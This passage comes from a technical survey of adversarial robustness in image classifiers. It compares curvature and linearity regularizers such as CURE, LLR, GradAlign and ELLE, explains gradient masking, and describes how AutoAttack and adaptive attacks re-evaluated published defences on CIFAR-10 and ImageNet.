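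The theorem compares classifiers that differ in one quantity, but training changes the gradient, the curvature and the loss gap together. The theorem also doesn't cover losses that are far from quadratic. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measured how adversarial training changes curvature in practice. They took a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples made with DeepFool. The Hessian's eigenvalues, averaged over 100 test images, shrank greatly.

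The extra training also narrowed the gap between single-step and multi-step attacks. At a budget of 4/255, the original network classified 38.0% of images correctly under FGSM but only 0.2% under PGD-20. Afterward, it classified 61.0% correctly under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD-20, so one step found nearly as many adversarial examples as twenty. This would be expected if the loss had become almost linear within the budget.

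### CURE

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then asked whether lower curvature causes the robustness or merely accompanies it. To find out, they trained for low curvature without training on attacked images. Their method, CURE (curvature regularization), starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$. A CIFAR-10 image has a Hessian with about 9.4 million entries, which is too many to compute at every training step. But the product of the Hessian with a single vector $z$ takes only two input gradients:

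$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h}.$$

If the entries of $z$ are independent standard normal numbers, the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Estimating that average well would take many random vectors, each with its own backward pass. CURE instead uses one direction in which the curvature is likely to be high,

$$z = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(g)}{\|\operatorname{sign}(g)\|_2},$$

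and adds the penalty $\lambda\|\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2$ to the loss, with the factor $1/h^2$ absorbed into $\lambda$.

The choice of direction has some empirical support. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of highest curvature was 0.43 in the normally trained network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, so penalizing most other directions would have had little effect.

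In the one-dimensional example with $h = 0.1$, the two gradients differ by 40, so CURE's penalty is $1{,}600\lambda$. Flattening the slope at the clean image would not change the penalty.

The step $h$ sets the distance over which the gradient should stay constant. A very small step would measure curvature at a point, which can be misleading in piecewise linear ReLU networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues increase $h$ from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs, then hold it there. They describe pixel values as running from 0 to 255, but a step of 1.5 on that scale would move each value by less than 0.03. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would move each value by about 6.9/255, close to the full attack budget. The 0-to-1 scale seems more likely, because they chose a finite step to capture changes across a neighbourhood.

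The networks first had ordinary training, then 20 epochs of training with CURE. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, under a PGD-20 attack at 8/255.

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-18, PGD-20 | 0.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean | 94.6 | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD-20 | 0.0 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

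CURE's robust accuracy is 7.4 points lower than adversarial training's on the smaller network and 4.4 points lower on the larger one, where its clean accuracy is also lower. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable. They suggest that the gap may come from higher-order effects of adversarial training that a second-order penalty misses, or from poor settings for $\lambda$ and $h$.

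The robustness held up under additional checks. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the larger network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients was less successful than PGD. Accuracy under attack rose from zero to about 40% without any training on attacked images, which is good evidence that low curvature contributes to robustness. The remaining gap makes it harder to accept the paper's stronger claim that reduced curvature is the main reason adversarial training works.

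"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" also presents CURE as requiring less computation than adversarial training, since its penalty needs two backward passes while a strong attack needs about ten. This count leaves out the double backpropagation required to update the weights. CURE should still save substantial computation, partly because it only fine-tunes an already trained network for 20 epochs.

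### Local linearity regularization

CURE looks in one fixed direction. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, search the whole budget for the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst. Write its error as

$$E(\delta) = \big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g^\top\delta\big|,$$

and let $\delta^*$ be the perturbation within the budget that maximizes it. For every $\delta$ within the budget,

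$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le |g^\top\delta| + E(\delta^*).$$

The attacker can therefore change the loss only as much as the gradient predicts plus the worst linearization error. $E(\delta^*)$ is a version of Finlay and Oberman's $\omega(\epsilon)$ for a single image. Local linearity regularization (LLR) penalizes both parts:

$$L(x) + \lambda E(\delta^*) + \mu\,|g^\top\delta^*|.$$

Each training step runs PGD from a random start to maximize $E$ rather than the loss, then updates the weights to reduce the expression above. This inner search makes LLR a hybrid of adversarial training and gradient regularization.

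The algebra makes the overlap clearer. Suppose that the true loss at $\delta^*$ exceeds the linear prediction and that $g^\top\delta^*$ is positive. With $\lambda = \mu = 1$, the clean loss and the gradient term cancel, and the whole expression reduces to $L(x+\delta^*)$, the ordinary adversarial training loss at that perturbation. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues gave the clean loss a weight of 3, the linearity error 3 and the gradient term 6. Divided by 3, their objective is then

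$$L(x+\delta^*) + |g^\top\delta^*|,$$

which is adversarial training plus a penalty on the gradient in the attacked direction.

Qin and colleagues also show that a linearity penalty can shrink the gradient's effect without the second term. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits, so a perturbation that changes them enough to matter usually bends the loss as well. If $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, then approximately

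$$|g^\top\delta| \le \sqrt{\frac{2E(\delta^*)}{p_y}}.$$

With $p_y = 0.5$ and a worst linearization error of 0.01, the gradient can predict a change in loss of at most 0.2. This may explain why CURE works even though it does not penalize the size of the gradient. However, the bound ignores the error of a quadratic approximation, and in practice removing the gradient term lowered robust accuracy from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet.

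For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues retrained the competing methods with the same architecture and softplus, a smooth substitute for the ReLU. They tested the models with two attacks at 8/255. The untargeted attack raises the highest wrong logit relative to the correct one, while the stronger multi-targeted attack tries each wrong class in turn. These are the results for a WideResNet-40-8, in percent.

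| Training method | Clean | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27 | 55.26 | 49.79 |
| TRADES | 88.11 | 51.65 | 50.53 |
| CURE | 84.45 | 47.69 | 45.51 |
| LLR | 86.28 | 54.95 | 52.81 |

LLR was three points more robust than adversarial training under the stronger attack, though slightly less robust under the weaker one. Its lead over TRADES depends on which TRADES network it is compared with. The published one, a WideResNet-34-10, reached 52.58% under the same multi-targeted attack. CURE was the least robust of the four methods, even after retraining.

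LLR saved little computation on CIFAR-10, where Qin and colleagues used 10 to 15 inner steps. The claimed fivefold speed-up comes from ImageNet, where LLR with two inner steps trained a ResNet-152 in 7 hours on 128 of Google's TPU cores, against 36 hours for adversarial training with 30 steps. At 4/255, LLR was also more accurate, with 72.7% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy against 69.2% and 39.7%. The robust accuracies come from the untargeted attack on 1,000 images, because targeting each of the 1,000 classes would have taken days. At 16/255, LLR had a clean accuracy of only 51.2%, and both methods had robust accuracies of about 6%.

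The adversarial training baseline is slow because it uses thirty attack steps. In Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training with four steps was almost as robust as with sixteen, at 45.9% and 46.1%. If training time grows with the number of backward passes, four-step adversarial training on ImageNet would have taken about six hours, slightly less than LLR. They didn't run that comparison, so LLR's speed-up is real for the recipes they used but may be due more to the slow baseline than to linearity.

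When both methods used two steps on CIFAR-10, adversarial training fell to 0.0% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, while LLR reached 44.5%. With one step, LLR reached only 1.6%. Two-step adversarial training probably failed because it was poorly tuned, since later work reached 48.4% with it on a smaller network, though under a different strong attack.

### GradAlign

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) later used a linearity penalty to repair one-step adversarial training instead of replacing it. FGSM relies on a nearly constant input gradient, so they tracked the cosine between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point nearby. In an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, this cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, as catastrophic overfitting reduced PGD accuracy from 40.1% to zero. The two gradients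 had become almost perpendicular, so a step along one was a poor guide to where the loss was high.

They also tested Wong and colleagues' suggestion that a random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. They trained with PGD but moved every perturbation to a corner of the budget, which removes the variety. The network was as robust as with ordinary PGD training, at 50.6% and 50.5%. They argue instead that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. A test of FGSM with no random start and a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255 supports this. With early stopping, it reached 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% from a random start.

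Shorter steps cannot cover the whole budget, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalize misaligned gradients directly. Their method, GradAlign, adds

$$\lambda\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big)$$

to the FGSM training loss, where $\eta$ is a random point in the budget. The penalty is zero if the gradients point the same way and $\lambda$ if they are perpendicular. Unlike CURE's penalty, it does not depend on their lengths.

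The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 in percent, averaged over five runs without early stopping. The attack is PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, at the same budget as in training.

| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 0.0 |
| Fast (random start) | 84.3 | 45.1 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0 | 47.6 | 58.5 | 28.9 |
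| PGD-2 | 82.2 | 48.4 | 68.7 | 9.9 |
| PGD-10 | 81.9 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 33.2 |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets. But double backpropagation made training take about three times as long as with FGSM, whereas PGD-2 needs only about one and a half times as many passes as FGSM. PGD-2 was also slightly more robust at the usual budget. GradAlign is more useful at 16/255, where PGD-2 collapsed in some runs and adding GradAlign raised its average from 9.9% to 29.8%.

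The older penalties could also prevent collapse when combined with FGSM training. At 8/255, a squared $\ell_2$ gradient penalty gave 46.7% and CURE gave 47.3%, close to GradAlign's 47.6%. At 16/255, the gradient penalty averaged only 13.6% and varied widely between runs, while CURE reached 25.4%. This pattern fits the first-order theory.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign did not help FGSM training on ImageNet at the standard perturbation budget of 4/255. Training did not collapse without the penalty, and it reached 30.6% robust accuracy, compared with 30.5% with the penalty.

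### Cheaper linearity penalties

GradAlign is slow because its penalty contains input gradients. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid them by comparing loss values at three points. Their method, ELLE, draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ in the budget and a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and sets $x_c = (1-\alpha)x_a + \alpha x_b$. If the loss were linear, its value at $x_c$ would be the same mixture of its values at the other two points. ELLE penalizes the squared difference:

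$$\lambda\big(L(x_c) - (1-\alpha)L(x_a) - \alpha L(x_b)\big)^2.$$

In the one-dimensional example with $x_a$ at $v = -0.1$, $x_b$ at $v = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the losses at the ends are 2.05 and 2.15, which average 2.10. The loss in the middle is 0.1, so the difference is 2 and its square is 4. The slope cancels in the average, so the difference comes only from the curvature.

On CIFAR-10, FGSM training took 5.1 minutes, ELLE 6.3 and GradAlign 15.9. ELLE thus took about a quarter longer than FGSM and needed memory for three extra copies of each image. At 8/255, plain FGSM training ended at 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. A variant of ELLE that strengthens the penalty whenever the linearity error jumps reached 44.3%, close to GradAlign's 44.7%.

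ELLE's benefit again depends on the perturbation budget. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 200 epochs to compare ELLE with N-FGSM, which prevents collapse by adding stronger random noise before the FGSM step. Under PGD-20, N-FGSM reached 41.9% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.4% for ELLE. At 16/255, ELLE led with 18.8% to N-FGSM's 13.8%, and at 26/255 N-FGSM's accuracy collapsed to zero while ELLE kept 14.3%. On ImageNet at 8/255, ELLE's adaptive variant raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 5.2% to 12.4%.

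Penalizing nonlinearity along random directions is a poor substitute for training on attacked images. On SVHN at 12/255, ELLE's penalty without FGSM images gave 5.1% robust accuracy in a single run, compared with 32.2% with them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise found that GradAlign alone did not significantly improve robustness. CURE does better without attacked images, probably because it penalizes curvature along the direction an attacker would take.

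*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports, from experiments on a simple network, that high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent collapse but is not required. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead penalizes the behaviour of abnormal training examples, whose loss falls when FGSM attacks them. A few of these examples appear before the collapse, and the thesis reports that suppressing them prevents it with negligible extra computation.

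*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the norm of the attack as training proceeds. This method takes 1.02 times as long as FGSM training. With a noisy start and an added consistency term, it reaches 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, within half a percentage point of the best one-step methods in the same benchmark.

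## Why small gradients can hide weakness, and how strong attacks find it

Most attacks used to test gradient penalties follow the input gradient. If such an attack fails on an image, there may be no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, or there may be one that the gradient doesn't lead to. The second possibility, called gradient masking, makes a failed attack weak evidence of robustness.

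### Causes of gradient masking

The simplest cause is a saturated softmax. Take the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, and multiply the last layer's weights and biases by 200. The logits become 400, 200 and 0. This scaling preserves the order of the logits for every image, so every prediction is unchanged and every adversarial example still works. But the gap of 200 between the top two logits reduces the second class's probability from 0.24 to $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds this probability to zero and the correct class's probability to exactly 1.

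The input gradient of the cross-entropy is the sum of the logit gradients, each weighted by $p_i - t_i$. Rounding has made all of these weights zero, so the input gradient is zero too. PGD changes each pixel using only the sign of its gradient entry, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image doesn't change. A random start helps only if it lands where the logit gap is much smaller. In exact arithmetic, PGD would still change the image, because the gradient entries would be tiny but not zero. Dividing the logits by 200 before computing the loss fixes the rounding problem.

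In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that small gradients hid the weakness of a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of the model's input gradient was zero, and PGD barely lowered its accuracy. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more successful.

A loss that is flat around the image and curves sharply further out can also mask gradients. Curvature alone stops FGSM but not PGD. For example, if the loss is $0.1 + 200v^2$, the gradient at the clean image ($v = 0$) is zero, so FGSM does not move. At $v = 0.01$ the gradient is already 4, so a small random displacement gives PGD a useful direction.

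A wide plateau is harder to escape. Suppose the loss stays at 0.1 until the perturbation is halfway to one particular corner of the $\ell_\infty$ budget, then climbs steeply. In an image with 3,072 values, a random start typically covers only about 1% of the distance towards any given corner, because most of its changes cancel. PGD therefore starts on the plateau, where there is no slope to follow. Small ripples in the loss can also make PGD fail by pointing the gradient in a useless direction. Carlini and colleagues note that weak forms of adversarial training can produce this kind of masking.

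Some defences add components that break the gradient by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which this happens:

- A non-differentiable operation, such as rounding pixel values, leaves the gradient missing or wrong.
- A random operation, such as resizing the image by a random amount, makes each gradient describe a version of the classifier that the attacker may never meet again.
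- A long loop of repeated computation makes the gradient vanish or explode on its way back to the pixels.

A gradient penalty adds no such component to the classifier. If a gradient-regularized network masks its gradients, training must have produced the masking, through saturation or the shape of the loss.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was an early defence that appeared to succeed because of saturation. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained one network with a softmax that divides the logits by a constant, called the temperature. They then trained a second network on the first one's class probabilities at the same temperature, and set the temperature back to 1 at test time. The second network learned logits large enough to give confident predictions even after the division.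 At a temperature of 100, a gap of 2 between logits after division becomes a gap of 200 without it, as in the worked case.

Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed this to gradients smaller by a factor of $10^{30}$. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel added in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood FGSM. This was little extra evidence, because FGSM depends on the same gradient that had almost disappeared.

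The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made three small changes to a standard attack, including reducing the size of the softmax inputs. The modified attack made the distilled network assign a wrong label of their choice to 96.4% of MNIST images, while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. They concluded that distilled networks resist targeted attacks no better than unprotected ones.

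In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner then introduced three stronger attacks, which always succeeded, with or without distillation. They also broke the defence by transferring adversarial examples that a source network misclassified with high confidence, a method that does not require the distilled network's gradients. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) proposes a revised version of the defence because attackers could by then evade the original.

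### Why gradient penalties need extra scrutiny

Gradient regularization shrinks the input gradient on purpose, whereas distillation did so as a side effect. A small gradient after gradient regularization shows that the optimization worked, but it is not independent evidence of robustness, because training can shrink the gradient in several ways and only some of them keep adversarial examples away from the input.

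Scaling up the weights of the earlier linear classifier shrank its input gradient without making the classifier more robust. Scaling also lowers the loss on correctly classified images, so minimising either the loss or the gradient penalty encourages it. Misclassified images counteract this because their loss grows with the scale of the logits, but a large network may misclassify few of its training images.

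Shrinking every gradient entry by the same factor does not stop PGD, because PGD uses only the signs of the entries. The gradient penalty gives a false impression of robustness if the entries round to zero, if the effects on different classes cancel, or if the loss is flat only close to the image.

Adversarial training can also cause gradient masking. A network can lower its loss on attacked images either by becoming robust or by making the training attack fail, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. Making the attack fail is harder with multi-step PGD, because the attack starts from a new random point each time and training uses the actual loss where the attack ends. Masking is therefore a greater concern with gradient penalties, though the difference is one of degree.

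Showing that a gradient-regularized network is robust requires evidence that does not depend on the gradient it was trained to shrink. Attacks on the logit gaps, gradient-free attacks and adversarial images transferred from another network should all do no better than a well-tuned gradient attack. The loss should also stay close to linear throughout the perturbation budget, not just near the clean image. A certificate would prove robustness for the images it covers. CURE passed one of these tests, because a gradient-free attack did worse against it than PGD. The certified error of Finlay and Oberman's smoothed classifier is also evidence of real robustness.

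### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to make such testing routine, with settings that stay the same for every model.

The first attack is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of $2\epsilon$, long enough to cross the whole budget, and each move also carries over part of the previous one. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far. This lets the attack explore the budget before refining the result. With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

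This attack avoids failures caused by a badly chosen step size, but a saturated softmax can still stop it. The next attack uses the same procedure on the difference-of-logits ratio,

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the ratio is $-1/2$. For 400, 200 and 0, it is $-200/400$, which is the same. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant or adding a constant to all of them has no effect, so scaling cannot make the gradient vanish. The ratio lies between $-1$ and 0 while the image is correctly classified and becomes positive once the label is wrong.

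Across 43 models, changing the attack's loss reduced average robust accuracy more than automating its step size did. Accuracy was 54.8% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.0% under the automatic attack with cross-entropy loss. Switching the automatic attack to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.5%.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Targeting classes separately also helps when effects on different classes cancel, as in the earlier three-class example, where FGSM moved towards the second class and missed the misclassification in the direction of the third. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but leave out 990 of the 999 on ImageNet.

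FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat, estimates its position from the gradients of the logits, and moves the image towards the boundary. FAB does not differentiate the softmax, so softmax saturation does not stop it. Croce and Hein also found that some misleading loss surfaces affected FAB less than PGD.

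The Square Attack needs only the classifier's output scores, so it can attack a classifier whose gradients are missing or useless. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to a wrong label, for up to 5,000 queries. On a defence whose activation function makes the output discontinuous, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the Square Attack was the most successful of the four attacks.

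The last column below gives each attack's worst failure across 49 models without random components. This is the largest gap, in percentage points, between a model's robust accuracy under that attack and its accuracy under the most effective of the four attacks on that model.

| Attack | Information it uses | Masking it can overcome | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic PGD, cross-entropy | Gradient of the loss | Stalling from a poor step size | 89 |
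| Automatic PGD, targeted DLR | Gradient of a scale-free logit gap | Saturation, cancellation between classes | under 12 |
| FAB | Gradients of the logits | Saturation, some misleading loss surfaces | 59 |
| Square Attack | Output scores only | Non-differentiable components, misleading gradients | 70 |

The attack on the targeted DLR loss is the most dependable single test, since every other attack fails badly on at least one model. For classifiers with random components, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each PGD step. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

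### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attacker works out why a particular defence might stop existing attacks, then removes the obstacle. Athalye and colleagues developed general methods for the gradient-breaking components they had identified. For a non-differentiable component $q$ placed before a network $f$, they run $q$ as usual in the forward pass but replace it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If $q$ changes the image only slightly, the identity function is good enough:

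$$\nabla_x f(q(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u = q(x)}.$$

Suppose $q$ rounds every stored pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A value of 117 becomes 112, and the true derivative is zero because a slightly higher value gives the same result. The attacker instead takes the network's gradient at 112 and applies it to the original 117. If the gradient points toward a higher value, two steps of 2 raise the pixel to 121, which rounds to 128. The approximate gradient is often slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but it finds adversarial examples that ordinary PGD would miss.

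For a random transformation $t$, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

This favours perturbations that work for most draws over those that work for only one. When a loop makes gradients vanish, Athalye and colleagues search over a different set of variables. They choose these variables so that the loop leaves the resulting images unchanged, which means the attacker need not differentiate through it.

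"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested its attacks on nine defences from ICLR 2018, none of which was an input gradient penalty. Seven relied on broken gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two, including PGD training, did not rely on broken gradients.

Researchers responded by including adaptive attacks in their own evaluations, but these were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. An adaptive attack on a gradient-regularized network might target each wrong class separately, use a loss based on logit gaps, and average gradients over nearby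 points to get a useful gradient where the loss is flat over a small region.

### The standard checks

Carlini and colleagues list checks that can reveal a failing attack without knowing the true robust accuracy. Most of them compare two attacks when one should clearly be stronger:

- PGD should find more adversarial examples than FGSM, and doubling the number of steps should make little further difference. If it does make a difference, the attack had not finished.
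- A larger budget should lower robust accuracy, eventually to the level of guessing. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be right on more than 10% of CIFAR-10's evenly divided classes.
- A gradient-free attack should succeed less often than a white-box gradient attack, because it has less information. Very few individual images should be exceptions.
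- Images transferred from a similar network should also succeed less often than a direct attack.
- Random noise should do worse still, even with 10,000 or more tries per image.

The result of a transfer test depends on the source network. In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, adversarial images made using a separately trained robust copy fooled their network far more often than those made using an ordinary one. For a gradient-regularized network, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture is probably a better source than an undefended one.

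Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, since the network may have learned to resist only that attack. Adding near-copies of it helps little. They stress that an ineffective defence could pass every check on the list, so the checks can expose masking but cannot rule it out.

### Gradient masking that AutoAttack misses

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built networks whose gradients were masked even though every component was differentiable. They placed a small denoising network, which hardly changes the image, in front of an existing classifier. They then froze the classifier's weights and trained the denoising network on images perturbed by PGD for at most one epoch with a very low learning rate.

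With the front end placed before an ordinary ResNet-18, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91% on clean images and 88% under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts. The Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, lowered accuracy to 1%, so the full AutoAttack would have exposed the network's weakness. An adaptive attack that ignored the front end when computing gradients lowered accuracy to zero.

The results were more troubling when the classifier had been adversarially trained. Boytsov and colleagues also built randomized ensembles, which pick one of three such networks at random for each query. The table gives percent accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The adaptive attack creates adversarial examples against the classifier without its front end, then uses them on the complete network.

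| Network with front end | Clean | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack added | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, trained at 2/255 | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| Single, trained at 8/255 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 60.8 | 43.6 |
| Ensemble, trained at 2/255 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |
| Ensemble, trained at 8/255 | 84.8 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 45.2 |

AutoAttack measures 90.8% robust accuracy for the ensemble trained at 2/255, but the true figure is at most about 18%. Randomness defeats the Square Attack because the output scores change from query to query, which obscures whether a change to the image helped. RobustBench excludes the ensembles because it does not accept randomized models. But AutoAttack also overstated the single networks' robust accuracy by 17 to 26 percentage points, even though those networks are deterministic and differentiable.

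Randomness alone does not explain the failure. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of ensembles of three different architectures without front ends to slightly below the average accuracy of the individual networks under PGD. Boytsov and colleagues also checked for numerical errors in the front end, so the masking probably comes from misleading gradients rather than gradients that round to zero.

The standard checks would have shown signs of gradient masking. The Square Attack beat the gradient attacks on the single networks, and accuracy under attack stayed above zero even at a budget of 1, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. The case also weakens the assumption that adversarial training is immune to masking, since PGD training produced the front end.

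### Stronger ensembles and other budgets

AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples when the gradients are useful. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, let a program choose which attacks to combine. At each stage, it adds the attack and number of steps that fool the most additional images per step. They built one ensemble for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and one for $\ell_2$, each using a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and ran them on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. For 29 of those defences, they found a lower robust accuracy than any previously known.

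Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to evaluating models at one budget and instead use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake. One run estimates robust accuracy at every budget, because an image counts as robust up to the size of the smallest perturbation found. They used 17 models to choose combinations of these attacks and tested the combinations on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model and up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image.

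Their largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at the standard $\ell_2$ budgets, where it found robust accuracies 1.5 points lower on average. At the standard $\ell_\infty$ budgets, it did so on only five, and AutoAttack was 0.2 points stronger on average. AutoAttack therefore remains a strong attack for the $\ell_\infty$ comparisons that dominate this field, at least on the robust models tested.

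Rankings changed more when the attack budget changed. Across the budgets tested, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places under $\ell_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10, and all ten models moved by at least two under $\ell_\infty$ attacks on ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues found one pair of models whose $\ell_\infty$ order reversed above the standard budget. The model that led at 4/255, with 53.9% against 45.2%, came from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' work on input gradients. The first-order approximation predicts that a lead gained through a gradient penalty will disappear at larger budgets, but a single pair is only suggestive evidence.

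These ensembles do not solve the problem that Boytsov and colleagues exposed. Every attack in Scionis and colleagues' pool follows gradients, and they acknowledge that the pool does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients.

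## What happened when published defences were re-tested

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of them from leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. They compared each result with the robust accuracy reported in the original paper. They used the same test for several early regularization methods and many forms of adversarial training.

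### Design and overall results

Croce and Hein used published weights where they could, asked the developers for others, and retrained a few models from released code. They attacked the full test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images. The gradient attacks took up to 1,900 iterations per image in total, plus the Square Attack's 5,000 queries. The original evaluations used a similar amount of computation on average, so the lower figures came mainly from a better choice of attacks.

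Of the models, 49 had no random components. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of them.

| Drop from reported to measured robust accuracy | Number of models |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Under 5 percentage points | 27 |
| 5 to 10 points | 8 |
| 10 to 30 points | 5 |
| Over 30 points | 8 |

The median drop was 3.9 points, so most published figures were slightly too high, but 13 of the 49 were too high by more than ten points. *Auto-ART* incorrectly describes the overestimate as more than ten points "in most cases". The largest drop was on MNIST, where one defence fell from 64.25% to zero.

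Classifiers with random components did worse. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, five of the six that Croce and Hein tested lost more than ten points of robust accuracy. One of these also used adversarial training, but its robust accuracy still fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

How much a model's accuracy drops on re-testing depends on the strength of the original evaluation as well as the weakness of the defence. The one model whose accuracy did not drop used local linearity regularization (LLR). Qin and colleagues had already tested it with a PGD variant that used 200 steps and 180 restarts, more computation than AutoAttack needs. A small drop therefore means that the first evaluation was careful. The accuracy measured in the re-test is a better guide for comparing the defences themselves.

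### Reported and measured accuracy

The comparison below includes two regularizers that need no attacked images. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) introduced JARN, which trains a classifier so that its input gradient looks like the image. *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Jin and Rinard, 2020) penalized differences in a network's outputs and internal activations between nearby inputs. Another defence, MMC, replaces the cross-entropy with a different loss. Croce and Hein tested it with and without adversarial training.

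The last three rows are variants of adversarial training. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, except that TRADES uses a slightly smaller budget of 0.031.

| Method | Clean | Reported robust | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 |
| LLR | 86.28 | 52.81 | 52.84 |
| CURE, WideResNet-28-10 | 83.11 | 41.4 | 38.50 |
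| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.41 | 36.3 | 33.70 |
| JARN | 93.79 | 15.5 | 0.26 |
| Manifold regularization, first version | 90.84 | 70.08 | 1.35 |
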